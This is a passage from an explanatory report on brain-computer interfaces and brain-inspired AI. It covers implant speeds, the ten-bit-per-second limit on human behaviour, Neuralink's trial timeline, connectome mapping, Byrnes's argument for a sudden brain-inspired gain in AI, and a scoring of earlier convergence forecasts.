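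Devices that need no surgery are much further behind. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* tested a headband that picks up signals from the forehead. The headband reached 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second, while the mouse reached 4.8 to 6.4, about ten times as much or more. The study used a different formula from Neuralink's, based on the difficulty of each movement, so the two sets of mouse scores don't contradict each other.

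Language speeds are easier to compare in words per minute. The table's last column converts these to bits as Zheng and Meister do, assuming five characters per word and one bit per character.

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Speech at a comfortable pace for listeners | 160 | 13 |
| Advanced typist | 120 | 10 |
| Metzger and colleagues' speech implant, 2023 | 78 | 6.5 |
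| T15's speech implant, at home | 56 | 4.7 |
| Neuralink, typing with ten imagined fingers | 40 | 3.3 |

The table doesn't account for errors, which would lower its figures, especially the one for 2023. Even without that adjustment, no implant comes close to ordinary speech, and a healthy person can already dictate to an AI model.

The bits in this table aren't comparable with those in the cursor formula, which treats every target as equally likely. A typist hitting 10 keys a second on a 30-key keyboard would score about 49 bits per second by the cursor formula, against 10 in the table. A cursor user at 8.2 bits per second could pick about 1.7 letters a second from a 30-key screen keyboard, which is only 20 words a minute. Reaching "human speed" in bits per second is therefore weak evidence of how fast an implant's user can write.

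### The ten-bit argument

Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, argue that a faster connection would make little difference because people themselves are slow. They estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, regardless of the equipment.

Their method counts only the differences that matter to a task. If a typist hits a key slightly harder, the text stays the same, so the extra force carries no information. Readers can also often guess the next letter in English text, so each character carries only about one bit. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when they have to type random letters.

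Zheng and Meister test whether people think faster than their fingers can move by looking at tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the competitor has to take in 65 bits. One record-holder did this in roughly 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. Although his hands had very little to do during that time, he was hardly faster than a typist. A champion who memorised the order of a deck of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits per second.

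The senses are not the limit. Zheng and Meister calculate that the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. The brain evidently discards almost all of this. Nobody has fully explained why, but part of the reason seems to be that deliberate thought handles one thing at a time. Chess grandmasters, for example, consider possible moves in sequence, although examining hundreds at once would give them an enormous advantage.

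Zheng and Meister therefore predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead.

The argument leaves some room for faster interfaces. In Zheng and Meister's table, reading runs at 28 to 45 bits per second, two to three and a half times as fast as listening to speech. If people could compose sentences as fast as they read them, an ideal interface might be about three times as fast as talking. There is no evidence that they can, but the 10-bit figure doesn't rule it out.

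Even tripling the speed at which people express themselves would have a modest effect on most work. Suppose someone who works with an AI model spends 20 percent of the time giving it instructions and 80 percent reading, thinking and waiting. By Amdahl's law, tripling the speed of the instructions would make the whole job only 15 percent faster. If the instructions took no time, the job would be 25 percent faster.

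### Does the argument miss anything?

One reply is that the estimate depends on what you count. Zheng and Meister list 13 bits per second for listening to English and 39 for speech in 17 languages, though the activities are closely related. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that they had left out the unconscious signals the body uses to stand, walk or recover from a stumble, and that including these would give a "vastly higher bit rate." But he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks, and writing instructions and checking an AI model's work are both conscious.

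Matt Angle of Paradromics, a company that makes implants, has an obvious interest in the question. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he largely accepts the low figure but argues that an interface still needs to record far more data than it finally sends. He compares it to a speed camera, which needs a sharp photograph to read the few characters on a number plate. This is a good reason to add electrodes, and it fits the finding that more electrodes reduce speech errors, but it doesn't mean that the user would have more to say.

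Angle also objects that the bit rate doesn't measure what an activity is like. In his example, a player throws a basketball into one hoop when a screen shows a cat and into the other when it shows a dog. The choice conveys one bit, and a robot could make the throw on command, but the player would lose the point of the game. This is a strong argument for giving a paralysed person rich control of a limb, but a weak one for implanting somebody who can already play basketball.

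The most interesting possibility is that an interface could read things people don't express. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) lists candidates including attention, fatigue, error signals and actions that a person is preparing but hasn't started. An AI model with access to this information might stop when its user spotted a mistake, before the user said anything. It might also predict the user's next words, so that the user didn't have to choose each one.

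Jiang, a biomedical engineer, points out that the brain also prepares many words and actions that a person then rejects. If the interface sent all of them, users would appear to say things they never meant to say. Users therefore have to confirm which ones they intend, and they have more to confirm as the interface reads more. Prediction would still save some effort, but a healthy person can already accept an AI model's suggested paragraph by pressing a single key.

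Jiang leaves open whether the brain contains a faster stream of plans or meanings that nobody has measured. All existing estimates come from people acting through ordinary bodies. The speedcubing result is evidence against such a stream but doesn't rule it out, because the competitor eventually had to use what he had memorised.

### Can a device write to the brain?

Sending information into the brain might matter more than reading it out if an interface could deliver a skill or a body of knowledge. Existing devices only make neurons fire by passing small electrical currents through nearby electrodes.

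Stimulating the brain with electrodes can produce useful sensations. Jiang cites an experiment in which artificial touch produced this way improved a user's control of a robotic arm. Brain stimulators also treat epilepsy and Parkinson's disease, and some newer ones adjust to the brain's activity. These devices interrupt or correct abnormal rhythms but don't convey facts to the patient.

Vision has been harder. Zheng and Meister wrote in 2024 that, after decades of work, everyone with an implant that stimulates the retina's output cells was still legally blind. A newer retinal implant, PRIMA, has since helped some people with age-related macular degeneration to read letters again. Neuralink wants to bypass the eye and stimulate the brain's visual areas. Its *Clinical Trials* page lists a study of this approach as upcoming and reports a first implant in a blind cat. Zheng and Meister suggest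 that software that describes a scene aloud would often be more useful than an implant, since people extract so little information from what they see.

There is little evidence that brain interfaces improve memory or attention. Researchers have modestly improved epilepsy patients' recall of word lists by stimulating the brain when recordings predicted a memory lapse. These patients already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. People with epilepsy often have memory problems, so the result may not apply to healthy people. Any improvement in attention from the consumer headsets mentioned earlier may be a placebo effect.

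Adding knowledge would require a different kind of device. Neuroscientists generally think that the brain stores memories in the strengths of the connections between neurons, and Zheng and Meister put the number of connections at about 100 trillion. An electrode can make neurons fire, but it can't set the strength of chosen connections, and nobody knows which changes would add a particular fact. An upload would also have to improve on reading, and at the speeds in Zheng and Meister's table, a person can read a 100,000-word book in three to five hours.

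Physical skills are harder still. In Jiang's example, a pattern of brain activity copied from one pianist to another would have to match the second pianist's hands, muscles, senses and habits of correcting mistakes, and practice produces that match. Stimulation might speed up practice by giving better feedback. Jiang's analysis doesn't cover facts and abstract ideas, so it leaves open whether a device could ever write those directly.

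### From patients to healthy users

An implant normally goes through small early trials, which mainly test safety, and then a larger pivotal trial, which has to show that it works well enough to be sold. In late November 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial called LINK for people with ALS. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that this permission does not cover marketing the implant.

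Neuralink calls LINK the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the United States. Its rival Synchron raised $200 million and was preparing its own pivotal trial for 2026, according to Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026). Synchron's implant reaches the brain through a blood vessel, so surgeons don't have to open the skull, but its electrodes sit further from the neurons and pick up a coarser signal.

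Neuralink's announcement didn't say how many people LINK will include or when it will finish. AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026) reports that follow-up lasts 24 months after implantation, though AiSeek appears to be a news aggregator and may not be reliable. If Neuralink implanted the first LINK participant in January 2027 and the last in July 2027, the final follow-up would be in July 2029. If analysis and FDA review took another year, approval would come in July 2030. Neuralink could reach the market by July 2029 if the FDA accepted results from 12 months of follow-up, but slow recruitment would easily push that date past the end of 2029.

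Europe and China are unlikely to provide a much faster route to healthy users. Neuralink has a trial in the United Kingdom, but Tesla Mag reported at the end of October 2026 that no health authority anywhere had approved its implant. The Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO), an intergovernmental body, expects the European Union and the United States to issue guidelines for neural implants that use AI in 2027 or 2028. DCO's *The Evolving Brain-Machine Interface* reports that China is aiming for technical breakthroughs by 2027 and a competitive industry by 2030. These plans should help developers, but an approval for paralysed patients wouldn't show that an implant is worth the risk for anyone else. DCO expects interfaces that enhance human abilities to arrive in about ten years.

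Very few people have implants so far. Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by late November. *Merge Ultrasound BCI*, from the unsigned industry tracker BCI.INTEL, estimates that around 100 people worldwide have electrodes inside the cortex.

Musk had promised much faster growth. On the last day of 2025, he wrote that Neuralink would begin "high-volume production" in 2026 and move to almost fully automated surgery, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk*. But Neuralink went from 3 participants at the end of 2024 to 21 in January 2026, or about 1.4 new ones a month. If "more than 30" means 31 to 39, it added 1 to 1.8 a month over the following ten months, so the pace of implanting has barely changed, even if production has grown.

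Trials of brain interfaces are too small to show that an implant is safe enough for healthy people. Neuralink says it has had no serious adverse events related to its device, but with 21 participants, the true risk could still be as high as 13 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To show that the risk is below 1 percent, Neuralink would need about 300 participants without such an event. If the number of participants doubled every year from 30, it would reach only about 240 by late 2029. Neuralink's safety claim also lacks outside scrutiny. The Drey Dossier, a Substack newsletter, wrote in December 2026 that the company had yet to produce a peer-reviewed paper on its human results.

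Implants also have to last. Some of the electrode threads in Neuralink's first patient pulled back from the brain soon after his operation in January 2024. Tesla Mag reports that the company then made changes, and that the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants. A healthy 30-year-old might want an implant for decades, but even the first patient has had his for less than three years, and replacing one would mean another operation. A company can also fail while people still have its implants. This happened to the main makers of early retinal implants, whose patients now have unsupported hardware in their eyes.

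Merge Labs hopes to avoid putting electrodes into brain tissue. Co-founder Mikhail Shapiro, a bioengineer, explains in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* that ultrasound can travel deep into tissue and pick up a signal if the right molecules are there to interact with it. Getting those molecules into the brain is hard, and CAFE cites reports that Merge Labs is considering gene therapy, together with an implanted ultrasound device. This approach would replace the risk of electrodes with the risk of altering healthy brain cells. BCI.INTEL lists the project as preclinical, with no published human data.

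### What could happen by the end of 2029

Neuralink will probably finish recruiting for the LINK trial by 2029, and it could have one-year results. US approval of an implant for severe paralysis is possible but less likely than not, because it would require quick recruitment, good results and a regulator willing to decide before the full two years of follow-up. Early human trials would be good progress for Merge Labs.

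Regulators are very unlikely to approve brain implants for enhancement by 2029. A few healthy people might still get them, because American doctors can generally use an approved device for unapproved purposes. Those people would take on the risks of surgery to control a cursor about as well as they could with a mouse and to write more slowly than they can speak.

External devices will reach far more people than implants. Policy Horizons Canada describes a Meta wristband that reads nerve signals for hand gestures, so the wearer can control smart glasses with small finger movements. It needs no surgery and could be very convenient when a keyboard is out of reach. But the wearer still has to move their fingers to communicate, a limitation Musk founded Neuralink to overcome.

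## Can brain data, brain maps or living neurons make AI better?

Several of AI's founding ideas came from neuroscience, and some researchers think the brain uses an undiscovered learning method that is far better than any developers use today. Others map the brain's wiring, train AI models on brain recordings, or try to compute with living neurons. The argument for a sudden improvement in AI depends mostly on finding that learning method.

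### What AI owes to neuroscience

An artificial neuron is a much simplified copy of a real one. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and fires if the total is high enough. With inputs of 1, 0 and 1, weights of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3, and a threshold of 0.6, the total is 0.8, so the neuron fires.

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) traces most of AI's big advances to findings about the brain. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled the neuron as a logic gate, and Frank Rosenblatt turned the model into a machine that could learn. Research on the visual cortex led to the convolutional networks behind AlexNet. The paper also connects the transformer's attention mechanism, which compares each token with earlier ones, to the way the cortex gives more processing to whatever is relevant.

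The link to attention is the least convincing of these. Engineers developed attention to improve machine translation, without needing a detailed account of how the cortex does something similar. A Stanford article uses transformers as evidence for researcher Daniel Yamins's view that AI can work well without following the latest neuroscience.

Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, studied which neuroscience papers cite AI research and which AI papers cite neuroscience. He concludes in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) that the connection is growing but narrow. Neuroscientists mostly take tools from AI, while much of what AI researchers take from neuroscience is classical concepts. Duarte thinks the methods behind recent AI owe "surprisingly little" to neuroscience.

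Citations could miss some of neuroscience's influence on AI. A commentary listed on The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page suggests following the people who carried ideas between the two fields. A researcher trained in neuroscience may use that training for decades without citing it, but this kind of influence is hard to measure or date.

The reasoning models of 2024 fit Duarte's description. They were trained with reinforcement learning, which has roots in the study of how animals learn from reward, but that idea was already decades old.

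Neuroscientists also take ideas from engineers. Murray, in *The promise of NeuroAI*, argues that engineers usually solve a hard problem first and neuroscientists then use the solution to form theories about the brain. He quotes the neuroscientist Sam Gershman, who thinks that the problem limits the choice of algorithm more than biology does. Two systems that solve the same problem may therefore end up with similar methods even if neither was copied from the other.

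The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) is an interview with David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has worked at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs. It suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still offer AI new insights in the long term. That timing doesn't favour a brain-inspired jump in AI by 2029.

### A roadmap in decades

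In August 2025, about seventy researchers and programme managers attended a US National Science Foundation workshop on NeuroAI, which applies neuroscience to AI and AI to neuroscience. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a first report on the workshop, collects open questions and personal statements from participants, who often disagree. A paper by Zador and colleagues with the same main title turns the discussion into a research plan.

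Both papers discuss at length how AI models learn. Fellous and colleagues point out that a language model learns on only two timescales. Its weights change during training, which is long and expensive. Afterwards, it can use new information in its prompt, but its weights stay the same. If developers keep training it on new material, it tends to lose some of what it learned earlier.

Brains seem to avoid this problem by using two memory systems. The hippocampus stores individual events after one or a few exposures, and the cortex learns general patterns slowly. During sleep, the hippocampus replays recent events, which gradually moves memories into the cortex. An AI version might keep recent experience in a separate store and mix it with older examples during later training. This method could run on GPUs, so developers could adopt it quickly if it worked well.

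Zador and colleagues plan for this and several other goals:

| Area | Within 5 years | 5 to 10 years | 10 to 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical world | Robots that keep adjusting to new objects and terrain | Models that predict the results of actions, tested on real robots | Robots that work independently in ordinary human surroundings |
| Learning | Models with several memory systems | Models that represent their own uncertainty | Agents that gain knowledge for years without losing it |
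| Efficiency | Chips for models that suit event-driven hardware | Three-dimensional chips that combine sensors, memory and computing | A supercomputer that matches today's large clusters on less than a kilowatt |
| Brain models | A coarse model of the mouse brain | A primate brain | A human brain with its peripheral nerves |

The plan's first period ends in about 2031, more than a year after the near term ends. Zador and colleagues also warn that five-year projections in fast-moving fields tend to be optimistic. They think ten- to twenty-year forecasts are more likely to be too cautious, because projects such as the Human Genome Project beat their long-term goals.

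Many of the early goals would also be easy to meet without much effect on AI. A team could meet the goal of building a model with several memory systems even if it performs no better than an ordinary model with a long prompt, because the plan doesn't set a score that the new model has to reach.

Zador and colleagues argue for their own field, but they accept that larger models may well continue to improve. They present their programme as preparation for the time when this stops, "whether the current paradigm plateaus in three years or in fifteen." Their strongest argument is in robotics, where AI struggles much more than it does with text. Even there, they note that some of the near-term work is well under way. Robots have learned to walk on natural terrain, and learned controllers have raced drones at champion level.

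### The argument for a sudden gain

The brain runs on about 20 watts, which adds up to about 3,500 kilowatt-hours over 20 years. Zador and colleagues estimate that training a leading language model takes around 50 million kilowatt-hours of electricity. That is enough to run about 14,000 brains for 20 years.

The difference in data is even larger. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in 20 years. A training run of 10 trillion tokens is about 45,000 times as much, if we treat a token as a word. So it must be possible to learn a language, and much else, from far less text than AI models use.

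Steven Byrnes, a physicist who researches AI safety at the Astera Institute, has made the most detailed argument that somebody could find this method suddenly. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) revisits an older scenario in which a small team takes AI from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or months, on very little hardware.

Byrnes thinks the cortex uses more or less one learning method throughout. The method can't be too complicated, because the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each letter is one of four, which takes two bits, so the genome would fit in about 750 megabytes, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. A trillion weights at one byte each take up more than a thousand times as much space.

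That comparison is a little misleading, because a model's weights hold what it has learned, while the genome mostly holds instructions for building and learning. The genome is more like the code that developers use to build and train a model, which is also short. The genome's small size suggests that the method is short enough to write down, but it could still be hard to find.

According to Shapira, in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Byrnes expects language models to level off before they become truly dangerous. He expects a different kind of AI to overtake them, using a form of reinforcement learning called actor-critic. One part of the system, the actor, chooses what to do. The other part, the critic, predicts how much reward will follow. After each action, the system calculates

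surprise = reward received + new prediction − old prediction

If the critic predicted 5 units of reward, the action brought 2, and the critic now predicts another 6, the surprise is +3. The system then makes that action more likely and raises its prediction for similar situations. (The usual formula gives slightly less weight to later rewards.) Some brain neurons release dopamine in a pattern that resembles this signal, though Zador and colleagues note that the real signals vary between brain regions and are more complicated than a single number.

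AI developers have used actor-critic methods for decades, so those methods can't be the missing discovery. Byrnes's proposal depends on combining them with a much better way of learning about the world, which he thinks the cortex has.

The gain would be sudden because most of the other ingredients already exist. Byrnes guesses that one gaming GPU might be enough to train and run an AI with human-level ability, and companies own vast numbers of more powerful chips. Neuroscientists have also published a huge amount of detail about the brain, which would become useful once somebody understood the brain's general method.

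The podcast directory Brapodd lists one section of an interview with Byrnes under the claim that getting from an early version of such an AI to superintelligence would take 30 person-years. If the work could be divided perfectly, ten people would need three years and sixty would need six months. A small team would therefore need the early version almost immediately to finish by the end of 2029. But a large company could assign hundreds of people, and AI models could do some of the work.

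### Could the gain arrive gradually?

The brain's low energy use is a weaker reason to expect a jump in AI on existing chips than its ability to learn from little data. Zador and colleagues attribute the energy gap mostly to hardware. Only a small fraction of the brain's neurons fire at any moment, and the brain has no von Neumann bottleneck, the delay and energy use that come from moving data between separate memory and processors. A GPU running the brain's method would still have that bottleneck, so the AI wouldn't match the brain's 20 watts. It could still save a lot of energy by needing less training, but closing most of the remaining gap would require new chips.

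Evolution also did some of the brain's training, through a vast number of trials, so a baby starts with many brain areas already laid out and connected. Zador made a similar case in a podcast for The Transmitter (2024), which covered how development and evolution might help AI learn from less data. If much of the brain's advantage comes from this starting structure, one learning rule won't be enough. Researchers would also have to discover which structures matter, perhaps one at a time.

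AI researchers have borrowed from neuroscience gradually. Convolutional networks, reinforcement learning and ideas about attention arrived decades apart, and each was useful without the others. The next borrowed idea could be a better form of long-term memory. Adding it to a language model might make the model much better at some tasks, but this wouldn't look like Byrnes's scenario, in which a new kind of AI overtakes everything else.

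Byrnes could reply that the pieces may be far more useful together, as in the example of arithmetic and data movement on a chip. An AI that learns efficiently but can't choose useful experiences might seem unimpressive until someone solves the second problem. He may be right, but progress towards the brain's method would then be almost invisible, so the argument is very hard to test in advance.

Even with the right method, the AI would need time to learn. A person takes about 20 years to become a capable adult. If the AI could learn from a simulation at 100 times normal speed, it would get through 20 years of experience in 73 days. If it had to handle real objects, it could learn only as fast as physical events happen, although many robots could share what they learned. Fellous and colleagues suspect that a body is necessary for general intelligence. If they are right, the gain would probably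 come more slowly than Byrnes expects.

Current AI models may also reach the same abilities first. By Byrnes's argument, a brain-like method has the greatest advantage if language models stop improving, but scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index show no sign of a plateau. Benchmarks don't test every ability, and language models could still level off in the ones that matter most. But each year of ordinary progress raises the standard a new method has to beat.

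Developers have also built several alternatives to the transformer that roughly match it but don't clearly beat it. This may mean that data and computing power matter more than the design, which would weaken the case for brain-like designs. Or the alternatives may all lack the same ingredient. In an interview with MIT's Poggio Lab, the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas compared the state of AI to the age of steam engines before physicists understood heat. He thinks some things we don't yet understand about brains would be very helpful to AI models.

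### How to map a brain

If nobody can guess the brain's method, a wiring map might help to reveal it. A connectome records which neurons connect to which, and where. To make one, researchers usually:

1. preserve the brain and stain it with heavy metals, so that the edges of its cells show up;
2. cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick;
3. photograph every slice with an electron microscope;
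4. align the images into a three-dimensional block;
5. trace each neuron through the block and mark its synapses, the connections where it passes signals to other neurons;
6. check the result and correct mistakes.

AI has helped most with tracing neurons. People can follow a neuron from slice to slice by eye, but a single neuron may cross thousands of slices and branch many times. Neural networks can trace every neuron at once.

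Software that traces neurons through slices of brain tissue has to be extremely accurate. If it follows a neuron correctly from one slice to the next 99.9 percent of the time, it has only a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 slices without a mistake. At 99.99 percent, the chance is 90 percent. A small improvement in accuracy can therefore save people a great deal of checking.

The complete map of the fruit fly's brain has roughly 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, according to Zador and colleagues. If checking the map took half an hour per neuron, it would take about 35 years of full-time work, which a large group of scientists could share. At the same rate, the mouse brain's 70 million neurons would take 17,500 years of work. If better software cut checking to one minute per neuron, the mouse brain would still take almost 600 years of work.

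Researchers have so far mapped only small pieces of the mouse brain in this detail. A map from the MICrONS project, published in 2025, covers about a cubic millimetre of the visual cortex and includes around 200,000 cells and about 500 million synapses. Not all of the cells are neurons, but even if they were, they would make up less than 0.3 percent of the neurons in a mouse brain.

Storage is another obstacle. If each point in a brain image represents 4 by 4 by 40 nanometres and takes one byte, an image of one cubic millimetre takes 1.6 petabytes, or 1.6 million gigabytes. An image of a whole mouse brain, about 500 cubic millimetres, would take almost 800 petabytes.

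AI is speeding up this kind of research. Mineault (2026), in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, credits AI advances with helping neuroscientists get better atlases, tools and models. But software can do little to shorten the time needed to cut and photograph a brain, so Amdahl's law applies here as well. The mouse model that Zador and colleagues consider feasible within five years is "coarse-grained", so it would leave out much of the detail of individual connections.

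### From a wiring map to a simulated fly

A map shows where signals can go, but a simulation also has to calculate when each neuron fires. In a simple model, the input to a neuron might be

input = w × (synapses from active excitatory neurons − synapses from active inhibitory neurons)

Excitatory neurons make their targets more likely to fire, and inhibitory neurons make them less likely to. If a neuron has 10 synapses from an active excitatory neuron and 4 from an active inhibitory one, its net input is 10w − 4w = 6w, where w is the strength of one synapse. The synapse counts come from the brain map. Researchers have to work out which neurons are inhibitory from other evidence, and they choose w so that the activity looks realistic.

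In this model, all synapses are equally strong and all neurons respond in the same way. Neither is true of a real fly. A wiring map also leaves out the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave when, for example, an animal is hungry or frightened. It records the connections at a single moment, so it doesn't show how they change as the animal learns.

Researchers can fill some of these gaps with machine learning. They keep the measured wiring fixed, let software adjust the unknown connection strengths until the network can do a task, and compare its activity with recordings from real neurons. Zador and colleagues cite work on the fly's visual system as evidence that wiring, combined with such measurements and models, can tightly limit the possible explanations of how a circuit works, but they also say that a connectome "does not by itself yield behavior."

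A simulated fly also needs a body and software that converts the firing of neurons into movement. Zador and colleagues report that initial simulations have produced biologically plausible motor patterns. This is an achievement, but the simulations fall well short of reproducing everything a fly does.

The 2026 claims about a simulated fly depend heavily on how the brain model controls the body. If a separate program coordinates the six legs, the brain model only has to signal when to start and which way to turn. The fly on the screen would look just as lifelike, but much of its skill would come from the separate program. A convincing test would scramble the connectome (the brain's wiring) and leave everything else unchanged. If the fly still walked, the connectome wouldn't explain the walking.

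Earlier brain simulations give some reason for caution. According to Inference, a magazine of science criticism, many people think the Blue Brain Project, which simulated parts of a rat's cortex on a supercomputer, revealed little or nothing about how the brain produces behaviour. In another project, IBM's Dharmendra Modha claimed to have reverse-engineered the whole cortex of a cat. Neither project had a complete synaptic map like the fly's, so today's researchers start from much better data.

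Reading memories from a brain map is an even harder test. The podcast Brain Inspired describes a $100,000 prize for anyone who can read one non-trivial memory from a static map of an animal's synapses. If scientists can't yet tell from an animal's wiring what it has learned, they will probably struggle to work out the general method it uses to learn.

The fly would be a good source of ideas for robots, if researchers can extract them. If each of its 50 million synapses counts as one weight, its brain is 20,000 times smaller than a trillion-weight AI model, yet the insect can fly, find food and avoid a swatting hand. But its circuits suit its own body. Zador and colleagues point out that a fly's visual system is tuned to the motion it sees in its own style of flight, so engineers can't simply copy the wiring into a drone.

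### Training AI on brain recordings

Another approach skips the explanation and uses brain activity as training data. A developer shows the same pictures or sentences to an animal or a person and to an AI model, and records the brain's responses. Training then reduces two errors together:

total error = task error + λ × brain error

The task error measures how often the model gets its ordinary task wrong. The brain error measures how badly the model's internal activity predicts the recording. The number λ sets how much the recording matters. At λ = 0 the recording has no effect, and at a very high λ the model may imitate the brain well but perform its task badly.

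Researchers have tried to improve image-recognition networks with brain recordings from mice and monkeys, mostly to help the networks cope with distorted pictures. They have also adjusted speech models to match brain scans of people listening to stories. Brain data could help because ordinary training data usually contain only the right answer, while a recording might also show which things the brain treats as similar.

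Proving that the brain data caused an improvement is difficult. Adding random noise during training can also make an image network more robust, so a noisy recording might help for the same reason. Extra training might also help, regardless of the data. A fair experiment would compare the model trained on real recordings with one trained on scrambled recordings and another given an equal amount of extra ordinary data and computing time. If the model trained on real recordings beats both, the brain data probably contain something useful. For commercial use, a comparison at equal cost would be a harder test, since brain recordings are far more expensive to collect than pictures or text.

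There is also very little of this data. T15, the man with the speech implant, has used his device at home for over 3,800 hours. If he had spoken for all that time at 56 words a minute, he would have produced about 13 million words with matching brain activity. Developers train large language models on trillions of tokens, at least 100,000 times as many. Brain data would have to be extraordinarily informative to make much difference to a leading model. It is more likely to help small specialised models, including decoders for brain implants.

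Some scientists train large models on brain recordings to predict how a brain will respond to something new. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists disagree about whether these models will help explain the brain. A model that predicts brain activity accurately may be as hard to explain as the brain itself. It could still be useful for quick simulated experiments, but AI developers would get no new learning method from it until someone worked out why its predictions were right.

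### Living neurons on a chip

Cortical Labs, an Australian company, uses neurons grown in a dish as part of a computer. In a 2026 demonstration, about 200,000 human neurons took part in playing the video game Doom.

The neurons sit in a dish on a grid of electrodes, and ordinary software turns events in the game into electrical pulses. The neurons fire in response, and the software translates this activity into commands such as turn or shoot. The company's earlier experiment, published in 2022, used the much simpler game Pong. The neurons received a predictable signal when they hit the ball and random noise when they missed. Their rallies got longer, which the researchers took as evidence of learning.

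In Doom, the player has to move, aim and react to enemies, which makes it harder to tell which part of the system has learned. If the software that translates the signals also adjusts itself during play, it may learn to get good results from whatever the neurons do. A rising score would then show that the whole system had improved, but not that the neurons had.

Researchers could test this fairly simply by freezing the software and seeing whether the neurons still improve, or by replacing the neurons' firing with random signals while the software keeps learning. If the system did equally well with random signals, the neurons would contribute nothing to the score.

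Ordinary programs are also very good at this kind of task. By 2016, small artificial neural networks were learning to play simple Doom scenarios from screen images. Living neurons would have to learn from much less play, or use much less energy, to offer an advantage.

Neurons in a dish are limited more by how they're connected than by how many there are. A fruit fly has fewer neurons but manages far more complicated behaviour. Its neurons grow into circuits that evolution has shaped for particular jobs, whereas neurons in a dish form their connections without most of that guidance, and adding more neurons wouldn't provide the missing structure.

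Living neurons use little energy themselves, but they need equipment to keep them warm and supplied with nutrients, and their electrodes need a computer. At the whole brain's average power per neuron, 200,000 neurons would use about 0.05 milliwatts. If the equipment and computer together used 50 watts, the neurons would account for about a millionth of the total.

Living neurons also lack one of the most useful features of AI models, which is that a trained model can be copied. A company can put the same weights on thousands of machines, but each new dish of neurons would have to learn from the beginning.

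## What do forecasters expect, and how did earlier convergence forecasts turn out?

People have predicted for decades that brains and machines would soon merge, and the dates for some of those predictions have now passed. The best-known set is in the 2002 US report *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*. Its contributors listed twenty benefits they thought convergence could bring within 10 to 20 years (2012 to 2022).

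### Scoring the 2002 report

The table scores six of the twenty.

| Vision | Situation at the end of 2022 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, broadband links between brains and machines, for use in factories, cars, the armed forces and sport | A small number of people had implants, mostly in research trials, and the fastest published system wrote 18 words a minute | Failed |
| Wearable sensors that inform people about their health, pollution and nearby businesses | Watches could record a heart rhythm and phones could find a restaurant, but few people carried a pollution sensor | Partly arrived |
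| Instant access to information anywhere in the world | About two thirds of the world's people were online | Mostly arrived |
| Easy cooperation across barriers of language and distance | Free translation software and video calls were in wide use | Mostly arrived |
| Bodies that are healthier, easier to repair and slower to age | Americans' life expectancy was less than a year longer than in 2002, partly because of the pandemic | Failed |
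| Efficient rockets, robot-built bases and mining in space | Companies were reusing rockets, but nobody had built a base or a mine | Partly arrived |

A different six forecasts would give a different count. The contributors attached no probabilities, so a failed forecast doesn't prove that they were overconfident. One contributor also expected intelligent machines to create enough wealth to meet everyone's basic needs within half a century, a deadline that falls in 2052.

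The brain link is the most relevant vision here, and research on it has progressed. In a roadmap for neural engineering, Grill (2026) recalls that twenty years ago nobody had an implanted interface that used recordings of single neurons, whereas "tens of individuals" now do. But the 2002 contributors envisioned using brain links in ordinary work and transport, and the Stanford Emerging Technology Review still describes headlines about mind-reading chips as closer to science fiction.

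The expected date has also moved. Halfway through the forecast period, the National Academies' *Human Performance Modification* (2012) described neural implants as "rather crude" and suggested that a more biological kind of interface might be found in the next 20 years. DCO's estimate for interfaces that enhance healthy people is still about ten years. Forecasters in 2002, 2012 and 2026 all put the important advance one or two decades away, but they were forecasting different devices, so they weren't postponing the same prediction.

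The two visions that mostly came true are both about computing and communications, and an older list shows the same pattern. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. According to *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80 percent of those about computers and communications.

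Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the list. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy concluded that they were overconfident, even if they meant only that most items had a good chance of happening.

### A simulated brain and an optical supercomputer

In July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a TED audience in Oxford that it was possible to build a detailed, working simulation of a human brain within ten years. He already led the Blue Brain Project, and in 2013 the European Union chose his much bigger proposal, the Human Brain Project, as one of its flagship research programmes.

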